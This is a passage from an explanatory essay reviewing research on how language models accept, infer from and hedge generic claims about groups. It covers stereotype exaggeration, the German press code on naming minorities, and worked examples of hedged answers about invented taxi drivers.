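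Abassy and colleagues then added two factors from psychology, whether a trait is characteristic of the category and whether it is striking. Almost every model accepted generics more readily when the trait was characteristic, as laying eggs is of ducks and having a radio is not of cars. Every model rated traits such as carrying malaria as striking, but this had almost no effect on whether it accepted the generic. On these results, a model would not accept "nurses steal from patients" on less evidence than "nurses are late" merely because theft is alarming.

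The last two factors came from the models' own explanations. When the small models gave reasons before rating a sentence, they tended to accept it on the grounds that it was factually correct, and to reject it on the grounds that it was inaccurate or covered too many members. So Abassy and colleagues also asked every model whether each sentence was accurate and whether it claimed too much. Accuracy had the largest weight in almost every model. This judgment already included most of the influence of prevalence and the other psychological factors, since a model tended to call a sentence accurate if the trait was common or characteristic.

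Asking whether a model accepts a sentence may partly be the same as asking whether it rates the sentence as accurate, so it is not surprising that models usually accept sentences they rate as accurate. The two questions aren't identical, though, because models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they had rated accurate. The difference is clear in a sentence like "Humans are over three years old", which is true of most people but an odd thing to say about humans. A harder problem is that a high accuracy rating for "nurses are late" doesn't show whether the model has applied a threshold of 50%, compared nurses with teachers or repeated what people often write.

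These ratings show which factors go together, but not whether a model uses them to reach its answer. Abassy and colleagues tested this in the six small models by changing their hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They worked in three steps:

1. They recorded the hidden states while a model read questions about a factor such as accuracy, and used regression to find the direction in which the states moved as the model's rating of that factor rose and its other ratings stayed the same.
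2. They gave the model the question about acceptability and pushed its hidden state along that direction at one layer, so that the new state was the old state plus a dose times the direction.
3. They measured how far the acceptability rating moved on its scale from −3 to +3, and compared this with an equal push in a random direction.

A push of one standard size towards "accurate" raised acceptability by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. The same push towards "striking" raised it by 0.22 to 0.51, and a random push changed it by 0.11 at most. Pushing towards "claims too much" lowered acceptability in all six models. Because a high number on that question is a criticism, this is evidence that a push doesn't simply make the model give higher numbers.

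A push can also be larger than any difference that occurs naturally, so Abassy and colleagues ran a further test in which they swapped the positions of sentences rated low and high on a factor. Swapping positions changed acceptability by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models when the factor was accuracy, but never by more than 0.07 when it was strikingness. The models therefore seem to contain information about which traits are alarming but make little use of it when they rate generics. None of this research singled out social groups, and Abassy and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such groups.

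### What a model infers once it has a generic

A chatbot that has written "nurses are late" early in a conversation may rely on that sentence when the user later asks about a particular nurse. How much it infers should depend on the wording, as it did for people in a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues. Four-year-olds and adults were most willing to infer that an unfamiliar bear had a new property after hearing that "all bears" have it, less willing after hearing "bears", and least willing after hearing "some bears".

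Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated this in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* with models that accept both pictures and text. They first checked that the models could do the basic tasks, as Gelman and colleagues had done with the children. In one test, the models had to say whether a picture contained, for example, an aardvark, and then whether it contained a cougar, a panda or a stained-glass window. The best of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered all twenty questions correctly for 66% of the categories. In another test, the models were shown groups of blocks and had to say whether all or some of them were blue.

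Two models did well enough on both tests to go on to the main experiment. Padmanabhan and colleagues told them that all bears, bears or some bears have a property such as "the T9 hormone", showed them a bear and asked whether it had the property. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no". In both models, "yes" was most likely relative to "no" after "all bears", less likely after the generic "bears" and least likely after "some bears", which is the same order as in people. In the models' internal representations, "every bear" lay close to "all bears", so the models were not just reacting to the word "all".

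This is good news about models' grasp of language, but it also means wording can affect a chatbot's later answers as well as its reader. If the two models treat nurses as they treat bears, the generic "nurses are late" will lead them to expect the next nurse to be late more strongly than "some nurses are late" would. The experiment used small models and animals, and it tested inference from a category to one member, not from one member to the category.

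Earlier research found models less careful about exceptions. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) studied how models handle generics such as "birds can fly". They generated about 370,000 examples for about 17,000 generics, including both instances that fit (sparrows) and exceptions (penguins). According to Abassy and colleagues' summary, models struggled with exceptions and moved too easily from a generic to a claim about every member. People make a similar mistake when they agree that all ducks lay eggs. Abassy and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Leidinger and colleagues in which models often changed their judgment of a generic after reading examples that were irrelevant to it or even supported it. This instability matters when a user tells a model a story, because the story may have little bearing on the general claim.

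### Groups that differ more on paper than in life

When a model describes how two groups of people differ, it can exaggerate the differences between the groups or understate the variation within each. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) looked for both errors using abstract paintings and inkblots. They chose these images because nobody has an established view of what Republicans or night owls see in an inkblot, so a model can't answer by repeating a familiar stereotype.

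Zhao and colleagues asked 300 people what they saw in four of the pictures. Each answer consisted of three objects, three concepts and one emotion. Other participants, 300 for each pair of groups, predicted what members of the groups would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did both tasks, and for the first they were given an instruction such as "You are a Republican". The researchers then had a model read each list of words and guess which of the two groups it came from or was about. If the groups' answers do not differ, the guesses should be right about 50% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini guessed correctly.

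| Pair of groups | What people really saw | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions | Llama's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 90% | 79% |
| Women and men | 54% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60% | 77% | 99.9% | 97% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 97% | 86% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things. People expected them to differ somewhat. GPT-4o mini predicted such different answers for the two groups that guesses about party based on those answers were right nine times out of ten.

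Zhao and colleagues argue that the models also make a different kind of error from people. Many psychologists hold that a stereotype exaggerates a real difference, which *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) calls the kernel-of-truth assumption. In its example, Asian students make up 60% of the top scorers in a US mathematics test. Someone who mistakes that figure for the share of Asian students who are top scorers will greatly exaggerate a real difference. People's predictions about the pictures also exaggerated slight tendencies in the real answers. The models' predictions matched neither the real differences nor the answers the models gave when they played members of the groups. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", and further training on the participants' answers did not remove it.

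The same two models made the predictions and did the guessing, so they may be good at recognising the stereotypes they produce and poor at noticing real differences between people. Using both models as judges only partly addresses this problem. For morning and night people, the table shows a gap of 19 percentage points between GPT-4o mini's predictions and people's, but the gap was only 8 points when Llama did the guessing. For three of the other four pairs, it stayed at 20 points or more. Both models are also small and much less capable than current ones.

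To measure how varied the answers about one group were, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers that gave the *i*-th word. *H* is 2 bits when four words are equally common, and about 0.24 bits when one word makes up 97% of the answers and the other three 1% each. The models' answers had lower entropy than people's for every pair of groups, and higher temperatures did not close the gap.

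Models also make some groups seem more uniform than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai found in 2024 that ChatGPT portrayed socially subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones. The later inkblot results suggest a broader problem, since the models' answers were too uniform for men as well as women and for Republicans as well as Democrats. But those results don't show whether subordinate groups are still portrayed as more alike, because the five pairs included no racial or ethnic groups. Either kind of uniformity matters for the user with one story. If a model represents nurses as nearly all alike, one late nurse would, on that representation, be stronger evidence about the rest.

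### What models write in ordinary answers

The studies of ratings and predictions all asked directly about categories, which most users don't do. *Not What, But How* (2026) therefore audited answers to ordinary questions. It had Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B each answer 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit forums about seven countries. The posts covered subjects such as careers, food and family. The instructions told the models only to be helpful and answer the question.

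Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, then checked the roughly 1.1 million answers for statements that attribute lasting traits to a whole group. None of the three models made such statements in more than 15% of its answers. Ministral usually made the most and Llama the fewest, though not on every topic. On questions about food in Korea, for example, Llama generalised about as often as Ministral, and both generalised more often than Gemma.

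The true rates are probably lower still. Two people checked a sample of 150 answers and agreed with only 71% of the judge's decisions that an answer generalised, but with 98% to 100% of its decisions that an answer did not. If the judge flagged 10% of a model's answers as generalising, the true share would be between about 7% and 9% after correcting for both kinds of error.

A low rate across all questions can hide a high rate on the few that matter. A model is much more likely to generalise about Indians when someone asks why her Indian landlord behaved as he did than when someone asks how to renew a passport, but the audit doesn't report cases like the landlord question separately. It also counts a harmless remark about what Koreans eat the same as an insult, and doesn't check whether either is true. The audit therefore shows how often three fairly small models use this kind of language,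 but not how often they use it without justification.

A model can also convey a stereotype by describing one member of a group in abstract words, without making a claim about the whole group. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli tested this in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (2025), using traits that Reddit users had called true stereotypes about themselves. They asked three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to write a short text about, for example, a German who is always on time. In other versions, the German was not always on time or had an unrelated trait, such as hating mice.

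People tend to describe a punctual German in abstract words and an unpunctual one in more concrete words. Sommerauer and colleagues scored how concrete the models' words were from 1 to 5 and found little difference between the three kinds of German. The Llama models averaged 3.06 and the Qwen models 2.92. Telling a model to write as a socialist, a conservative or a member of Generation Z also changed the scores very little. For Llama-3.1-70B, political roles lowered the score for the stereotypical texts from 3.00 to 2.84, and generational roles left it at 3.00.

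Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes. Their results fit a more favourable reading equally well, because bias in people shows up as a difference between how they describe expected and unexpected behaviour, and these models showed hardly any difference. The human texts, which averaged 3.35, are not closely comparable, since they were brief comments that people had written about themselves. The finding about roles is firmer, so a developer who wants a chatbot to describe people more concretely should not expect to achieve this by giving it a persona.

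### Models that learn about a group from cases

None of these studies gives a model a few cases and asks about the group, as the user with the late nurse does. The closest experiment is in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Participants read 39 statements about good and bad deeds by members of two invented animal communities, then chose a teammate from one of them. One community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 good and 4 bad. The ratio is the same, so the statements give no obvious reason to prefer either community.

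People chose the less-described community 46% of the time, close to an even split, while the nine models chose it 15% of the time on average. The newer GPT models came somewhat closer to an even split than the older ones, with GPT-5 choosing it 13% of the time and GPT-5.2 12%, compared with 4% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the imbalance, but they still chose the less-described community 20 percentage points less often than people did.

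Mai and colleagues treat this as seeing a pattern that isn't there, but a careful statistician might also prefer the larger community. If she starts by considering every share of good deeds equally likely, her estimate is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but someone who has to choose and goes by the higher estimate will choose the larger community every time.

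The researchers partly answered this objection with a further test, in which they changed the larger community's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones so that the smaller community had the better ratio. The statistician's estimates become 65.4% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller, so she should switch to the smaller one. The four models in this test still mostly chose the larger community, and GPT-5.2 chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. But if the statistician had begun with a moderate expectation that about half of all deeds are good, such as Beta(3, 3), her estimates would be 63.3% and 63.2%, and she would stay with the larger community. The experiment therefore shows that these models favour a group they have read more about, but not that this is always a mistake.

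Such a preference could harm minorities whether or not it is a mistake. A model's training data usually contains less about a small group than about a large one, and someone using the model to help choose tenants or employees might turn away members of the small group for that reason alone. Mai and colleagues reduced the effect in three small models by adjusting the models' internal states. In Llama-8B, for example, this raised the share of choices for the less-described community from 17% to 35%.

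*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines something closer to learning from a single case. In the experiment, models assigned tasks to members of artificial demographic groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models still came to favour some groups for some tasks, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants. One success can be enough to start such a pattern. Suppose members of groups A and B are equally good at a job, and an employer's first hire comes from A and does well. If she keeps hiring from A because it worked, she will never learn that members of B are just as good. She need not hold any false belief about B, so asking what she thinks of the two groups might not reveal the pattern.

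### When the user wants a pattern

There is even less evidence about how models respond when users press them to generalise. Grok's posts about the surname Steinberg show that a chatbot can join in with a hostile thread, and Zhu's conversations with ChatGPT-3.5 show that one can also hedge about a well-documented pattern. We can't tell from either how much the user affected the model's behaviour, because nobody put the same question to the same model with and without the pressure.

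No published experiment appears to give a model one or a few cases about a real social group and measure what it then concludes about the group. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. The researchers would vary four things:

- the number of cases in the user's message: none, one, three or twenty
- the group: an invented people, an occupation or a nationality
- the trait: one that varies between people, such as lateness, or one that a shared rule would give to everyone, such as wearing a uniform
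- the pressure: a neutral question, a leading one ("they're all like that, aren't they?") or a user who repeats the claim after the model has hedged

The test needs some messages with no story. A model's claim that nurses are often late because of their schedules may come from its training, and we can tell whether a story made a difference only by comparing the answers with and without it. Some messages should also describe a nurse who was on time, to see whether good behaviour changes the answer as much as bad behaviour does.

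Researchers would need to measure both the wording of each answer and the model's estimate of prevalence. They could sort the wording into claims about the incident, the sample or the population, and generics such as "nurses are late". They could ask for the estimate in a separate conversation that contains the same story. Suppose a model initially estimates that 10% of nurses are late, with as much confidence as a sample of 100 nurses would justify. If a randomly chosen nurse turned out to be late, the estimate should rise to 11/101, or 10.9%. It should rise by less if the user mentioned the nurse because she was late. A jump to 30% would mean that the model had generalised from the case. If the estimate stayed near 11% but the model told an insistent user that nurses are late, the problem would be how it responds to pressure, and training it to estimate more accurately would not fix that.

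The four lists give 72 combinations. With 100 answers to each, the experiment would need 7,200 answers per model, about one and a half times as many as Peters and Chin-Yee collected in total from the ten models they tested.

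## How to hedge single incidents, statistics and generics

A model can correctly estimate that 11% of nurses are late and still mislead a user by writing "nurses are late". The usual remedy is a hedge, which is wording that limits how certain, broad or well sourced a claim sounds. Different hedges limit different things, so a hedge that fixes one fault in "nurses are late" leaves the others.

| What the hedge limits | Example | What the reader still doesn't know |
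|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Nurses might be late." | How many nurses, where, and what the doubt is about |
| Source | "One study suggests that nurses are late." | How many nurses, and which ones the study covered |
| Scope | "Nurses in this city were late in March." | How many of the city's nurses |
| Quantity | "15% of nurses are late at least once a month." | Whether other workers are late as often, and why |
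| Variation among members | "Nurses are late, but every nurse is different." | How many nurses, and how much they differ |
| Cause | "Nurses are late because their schedules allow too little time for driving." | How many nurses, and how good the evidence is |

Writers often say that a group "might" have a trait when in fact some of its members have it and others don't. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hospital has adopted a rota that makes every nurse late. At a second hospital, 30% of the nurses are always late and the rest never are. "The nurses might be late" suits the first hospital, and "some of the nurses are late" suits the second. A patient's first nurse has a 30% chance of being late at either hospital. If that nurse arrives on time, the patient at the first hospital can expect the other nurses to be on time too, but at the second hospital the next nurse still has about a 30%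 chance of being late.

Adding hedges doesn't help unless they supply the missing information. "Some research suggests that some nurses may sometimes be late" is hedged several times, yet it is true of every occupation. "In a March survey of the city's nurses, 15% said they had been late" limits the claim to a particular source, place, date and quantity without using any cautious words. The reminder that every nurse is different is the hedge Zhu objected to when ChatGPT offered it instead of information.

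### How readers respond to "might", "suggests" and the past tense

*Generics in science communication*, a 2026 paper by Uwe Peters and colleagues, compared models' ratings of generics with people's and measured how hedges change those ratings. Its 432 participants included 192 with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent psychology and medical articles. Six were generics, such as the claim that statins reduce the risk of serious heart problems. Six were in the past tense, and six were hedged, two with "might" and four with "the study suggests that".

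Different people saw the same finding in different wordings, which separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the finding. On three five-point scales, participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same questions 50 times. The table shows how much the average rating changed when another wording replaced a generic.

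| Wording | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| "Might" or "the study suggests" | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Readers thought the generics applied more widely than the past-tense claims but rated them 0.05 points less credible on a five-point scale. This suggests that a writer can change "nurses are late" to "nurses were late" without losing credibility, though the difference is too small to conclude that the past tense makes a claim more credible.

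Changing generics to the past tense narrowed laypeople's reading of them less than it narrowed experts'. Psychologists and biomedical researchers already read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. A researcher who writes "were late" may expect readers to think only of the nurses in the study, but many laypeople will still apply the finding to nurses in general.

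ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generics 1.05 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.69 points higher. The past tense lowered the models' ratings of breadth less than laypeople's, if at all. A model that treats "were late" and "are late" as equally broad may readily replace one with the other in a summary, although ratings can't show why a model writes as it does.

The researchers asked which of four wordings would best report that a treatment had a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the 345 people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests", 16% the past tense, 12% "might" and 6% the bare generic. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" in 56% of its answers. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52%, and one of its explanations was that hedges can dilute the message for non-experts. People more often called the generic overconfident. One complained that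 nobody needs a study to say that a treatment "might" work, and another that "was effective" sounds as if the treatment has stopped working.

People preferred "this study suggests" even though hedged claims had received lower credibility ratings. The paper points out that some of the hedged claims used "might", which most respondents disliked. But only a third of the hedged sentences used "might", and the published averages don't separate the two hedges. The two findings may be compatible anyway. A reader can prefer "suggests" because it makes the result of a single study sound less certain, and a lower credibility rating is then a sign that the hedge worked.

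A source hedge can also strengthen a claim, depending on the verb. In experiments by DeJesus and colleagues (2019), summarised in *Generics in science communication*, undergraduates tended to find generics with "might" or "suggests that" weaker than bare generics. But they often judged generics introduced by "shows" or "demonstrates" to be at least as conclusive, broad and important as bare ones. So "a survey shows that nurses are late" may convince readers more than "nurses are late".

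These experiments concerned scientific findings, and only a few of the 18 conclusions in the 2026 research were about anything like a social group, such as musicians and actors or autistic people. Participants also saw each sentence without its article. People who already resent a group may pay less attention to "suggests" than people reading about statins do. "One study suggests that nurses are late" still contains the whole generic, so a reader who forgets the study remembers only "nurses are late".

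### Whether a quantifier is enough

Replacing the generic with "most nurses" or "some nurses" seems better than adding a source. Listeners infer more from these words than they literally mean, but still learn something about quantity. A more serious worry is that people may treat the quantified statement as a generic anyway.

In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 adults to answer yes or no to statements with "all", with "some" or with no quantifier (generics). Participants accepted statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" 51% of the time, although drakes lay none, and statements such as "all tigers have stripes" 78% of the time, although an occasional albino has none. One theory is that generics are the mind's default way of generalising, so people who don't make the effort to judge an "all" statement properly judge the generic instead.

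The experimenters considered several other reasons why people might agree that all ducks lay eggs. One was not knowing that male ducks don't, but most participants did know. Even so, asking them about male ducks first cut agreement from 51% to 19%, according to Neufeld and colleagues. Participants might also have taken "all ducks" to mean every species of duck, or only the females. To discourage both readings, Leslie and colleagues told another 27 people how many ducks there are in the world before asking whether all of them lay eggs. Agreement fell to 30%, so these readings may account for part of the effect, though the large number could also have made people think harder.

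Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues argue that the remaining errors have more to do with the word "all". Neufeld and colleagues explain that people use "all" loosely to mean "very many", and can also use it for a group acting together, in the sense that ducks collectively lay eggs. Speakers also routinely restrict such words to the people or things under discussion. If someone says that there was rhubarb in the pie and everyone developed a rash, "everyone" means everyone who ate the pie. Leslie and colleagues did not control for the loose or collective use of "all", and they tested ignorance, the species reading and the females-only reading one at a time, so a combination of these causes might produce the whole effect.

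The critics tested the idea of restriction with stories about a zoo. In one version, the zoo's three tigers were all white. The critics predicted that "each tiger has stripes" would sound false, because "each" refers to the tigers in the story, while "all tigers have stripes" can still be about tigers in general. In several languages, the choice between "all" and "each" made a difference in the direction they predicted, which would not be expected if people simply heard every such sentence as a generic.

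Whichever side is right, people make this error much less often with traits they don't regard as part of a kind's nature. In the first experiment, participants accepted only 13% of statements such as "all cars have radios" and 14% of statements about dangers, such as "all pit bulls maul children". Few people are therefore likely to accept "all drivers overcharge" merely because they accept "drivers overcharge". Someone who believes that dishonesty is part of a group's nature, as laying eggs is part of a duck's, might be an exception.

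People can also understand a quantifier and then forget it. In an experiment in *Remembering Generalizations* (2026), 1,189 adults heard 16 statements about the Zarpies, the invented people of the picture books, mixed with 16 statements about other things. Some participants heard only generics about the Zarpies. Others heard statements containing "all", "most" or "some", or statements about individual Zarpies. Some participants recalled the statements immediately and again a week later, and others only after a week.

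Participants misremembered quantified statements as generics more often than the reverse. Earlier research had found this in adults for "all" and "most", and the new experiment found it for "some" too. The week's delay made no significant difference, so people don't seem to lose the quantifier gradually. In all 615 cases where a participant recalled a quantified statement as a generic at the first test, the quantifier was still missing at the second. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose the quantifier when they first store the sentence.

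That conclusion is less certain than the bias itself. A participant who writes "Zarpies sleep in trees" at the first test may remember her own answer a week later, which would also make the two tests agree. The comparison with people tested only once avoids this problem, but it measures forgetting over time and can't show whether the word is lost during storage or recall.

Such losses also can't fully explain stereotypes. Neufeld and colleagues mention an objection by Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022). If people automatically turned quantified statements into generics, "some women are good at maths" would become "women are good at maths", and counterexamples would weaken a stereotype as fast as other reports strengthened it. This doesn't commonly happen, so people's existing beliefs and circumstances must also affect what they generalise.

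Quantifiers are still worth including in a chatbot's answer, because the user may act on it as soon as she reads it. The memory experiment included no percentages, so it doesn't show whether adults remember "15% of nurses" better than "some nurses". A writer can allow for forgetting by choosing a sentence that is less misleading without its quantifier. Without "some", "Some nurses are late" becomes a claim about nurses in general, while "Some visits start late because the schedule is too tight" becomes too broad but doesn't accuse nurses. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

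### When to mention the group at all

A claim about an incident involving one person needs no quantifier, but the speaker still has to decide whether to name that person's group. The shopkeeper who told Saul that many Asian men are abusive to women added that a friend of her friend was Asian and abused his wife. Saul grants that this may well have been true. The statement contained no generic, but it still disturbed Saul because nothing in the story depended on the man being Asian.

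Mentioning the man's ethnicity implied that it mattered, as it did with "many Asian men", and a listener could easily conclude that men of that ethnicity are prone to abuse. Hedging on confidence, scope or quantity doesn't remove this suggestion. A listener who hears "One Asian man, who may not be typical, abuses his wife" may still wonder why the speaker mentioned that he was Asian. To remove the suggestion, the speaker has to leave out the word "Asian" or explain why they included it.

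The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) covers crime reporting in guideline 12.1 of its press code. Reporters must take care that mentioning a suspect's or offender's membership of an ethnic, religious or other minority does not lead to a discriminatory generalisation from one person's misconduct. As a rule, they should leave it out unless there is a justified public interest, and they should bear in mind that mentioning it could stir up prejudice. The council says the guideline does not ban such mentions.

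The current wording dates from March 2017, and the Deutscher Presserat later published principles for applying it. The public interest has to outweigh any discriminatory side effects, and the council does not count mere curiosity as a public interest. If a newspaper prints a suspect's nationality from a police statement, the council still holds the newspaper responsible for that decision.

Leaving out the group can make readers suspicious. The left-wing daily *junge Welt* describes a regional newspaper whose survey found that one in four subscribers believed the paper concealed the origin of foreign offenders to spare them. *junge Welt* opposed the 2017 wording as a victory for the far right, and argues that the change has neither reduced prejudice nor restored trust. It says that readers now fill the comments under reports about German suspects with racist speculation. One newspaper's survey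 and a partisan paper's impression of online comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that neither omitting nor disclosing a suspect's origin reliably prevents readers from generalising.

A model can follow the German rule when it chooses the details itself. If a user asks how to dispute a taxi fare and mentions the driver's nationality in passing, the model can explain the complaints procedure without repeating the nationality. When the user asks about the group itself, avoiding its name would only make the answer harder to follow. The model then has to say what the evidence shows about the group, or that it shows nothing.

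Developers have written rules that bear on these answers. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. They also called for treating individuals and groups consistently in similar contexts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it.

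The OpenAI ranking rightly counts unnecessary hedging as a flaw. But these rules about certainty don't settle how many members of a group a claim covers. If a model is properly unsure whether nurses are late and writes "nurses might be late", the user still can't tell whether it means 5% of nurses or 95%.

A rule of consistent treatment is easier to check, because a developer can swap one group's name for another, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the wording changes. If the model has equally good figures for both groups but writes "6% of local drivers" and "some immigrant drivers", it is replacing a figure with an insinuation about immigrants. Guideline 12.1 instead gives minorities special protection, on the ground that they suffer more from prejudice. A model could combine the two approaches by applying the same standard to claims about any group and taking more care before naming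 a minority unprompted.

### Three overcharging drivers

Suppose a user says that three friends have each told her about a Merenian taxi driver who overcharged them, and asks what Merenian drivers are like. The Merenians are an invented nationality, all the figures below are invented too, and the replies only illustrate possible wording. If the model has no evidence apart from the three stories, it could answer like this:

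> "It sounds like those three drivers charged your friends too much. Three stories can't show how common that is among Merenian drivers, or whether other drivers do it less, because people mostly pass on stories about rides that went wrong. If your friends kept their receipts, the city's licensing office can check the fares."

"It sounds as though" hedges the claim about the incidents, because the model has only a third-hand account of them and a night surcharge might explain one of the fares. "Those three drivers" limits the claim to the people in the stories. "Charged too much" describes what happened without adding a motive that nobody has established, as "cheated" would. The second sentence answers the question about the group and explains why the stories can't settle it, so the user can judge the reason for not generalising.

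"Merenian drivers may overcharge" would be a poor substitute. Drivers of any nationality may overcharge, so saying it about Merenians would suggest that the stories gave the model some reason to suspect them in particular. "Every driver is different" would be harmless, but she already knows it.

Suppose the model also finds a consumer website's poll, which anyone could answer. This is a convenience survey, meaning it reached the people who were easiest to reach.

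> "In a poll on a consumer website last month, 120 of the 400 passengers who replied said that a Merenian driver had overcharged them. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a poll like that, so the real share is probably lower. The poll didn't cover other drivers."

The phrase "who replied" stops the reader from treating 30% as the share for all passengers, and "said" makes clear that nobody checked the fares. The warning about complaints gives the direction of the likely error, which "this poll may not be accurate" would not. The error could be large. If overcharged passengers were five times as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of about 8% would produce the 30%. The poll also counted passengers, not drivers, so a couple of dozen drivers could account for all 120 complaints. The last sentence of the reply rules out a comparison that the user might otherwise make.

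The wording that most people preferred for scientific findings would work poorly here. "A poll suggests that Merenian drivers overcharge" hedges by citing a source, but it leaves out the count and the fact that passengers chose whether to take part, and it still makes a generic claim about Merenian drivers.

A claim needs fewer hedges when the evidence for it is better. Suppose city inspectors take one test ride with each of 1,000 Merenian drivers and 1,000 other drivers, all chosen at random, and compare every fare with the official rate.

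> "On test rides in the city this spring, 88% of Merenian drivers charged the correct fare and 12% charged too much. Among other drivers, 6% charged too much. These figures don't show the reason for the difference."

This reply no longer needs any wording about confidence, because chance is unlikely to explain the gap in samples of this size. "Some Merenian drivers may overcharge" would now be too cautious, and it would mislead readers by hiding both how few do and that the proportion is twice as high as among other drivers. The place and date limit the scope, and readers can tell from "on test rides" that a driver who overcharges only occasionally might have been counted as honest. The 88% figure already shows how much members vary, so the reply doesn't need a separate reminder about individuals. "Twice as likely to overcharge" would be accurate, but without the figures of 12% and 6%, a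 reader might imagine 80% and 40%.

The last sentence of the reply hedges about cause. Without it, a reader may assume that the drivers themselves are the cause, when inspectors might later discover that one leasing company's meters often run fast.

| Drivers | Share who lease from the company | Overcharging in its cars | Overcharging in other cars | Overcharging overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merenian | 50% | 20% | 4% | 12% |
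| Other | 12.5% | 20% | 4% | 6% |

Merenian and other drivers overcharge equally often in the same kind of car, at a rate of 20% in the company's cars and 4% in other cars. The overall rates differ only because half of Merenian drivers lease from the company, compared with an eighth of other drivers. The overall rate is therefore 12% for Merenians (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4%) and 6% for other drivers (0.125 × 20% + 0.875 × 4%). When the company repairs its meters, overcharging falls to 4% in both groups. The repair is stronger evidence than the table that the meters caused the overcharging, because drivers who lease from this company might also have differed from the rest in some way that the table doesn't show.

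> "On test rides in the city this spring, 12% of Merenian drivers and 6% of other drivers overcharged. The difference came from one leasing company whose meters ran fast. Half of the Merenian drivers leased their cars from it, compared with one in eight of the others. Since the company repaired its meters, the rate has been 4% for both groups."

The explanation replaces the hedge about cause and shows how far the spring figures apply. They no longer hold for the city, because the company has repaired the meters, and they were never a reason to expect the same of Merenian drivers in a city where that company doesn't operate.

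Even once the cause is known, "Merenian drivers overcharge" would be a bad summary. If a short general statement is useful, it should be about the company's cars, because the overcharged passengers had all ridden in them. If another user asks why taxi fares in the city were too high that spring, the model can name the company and has no reason to mention Merenians.
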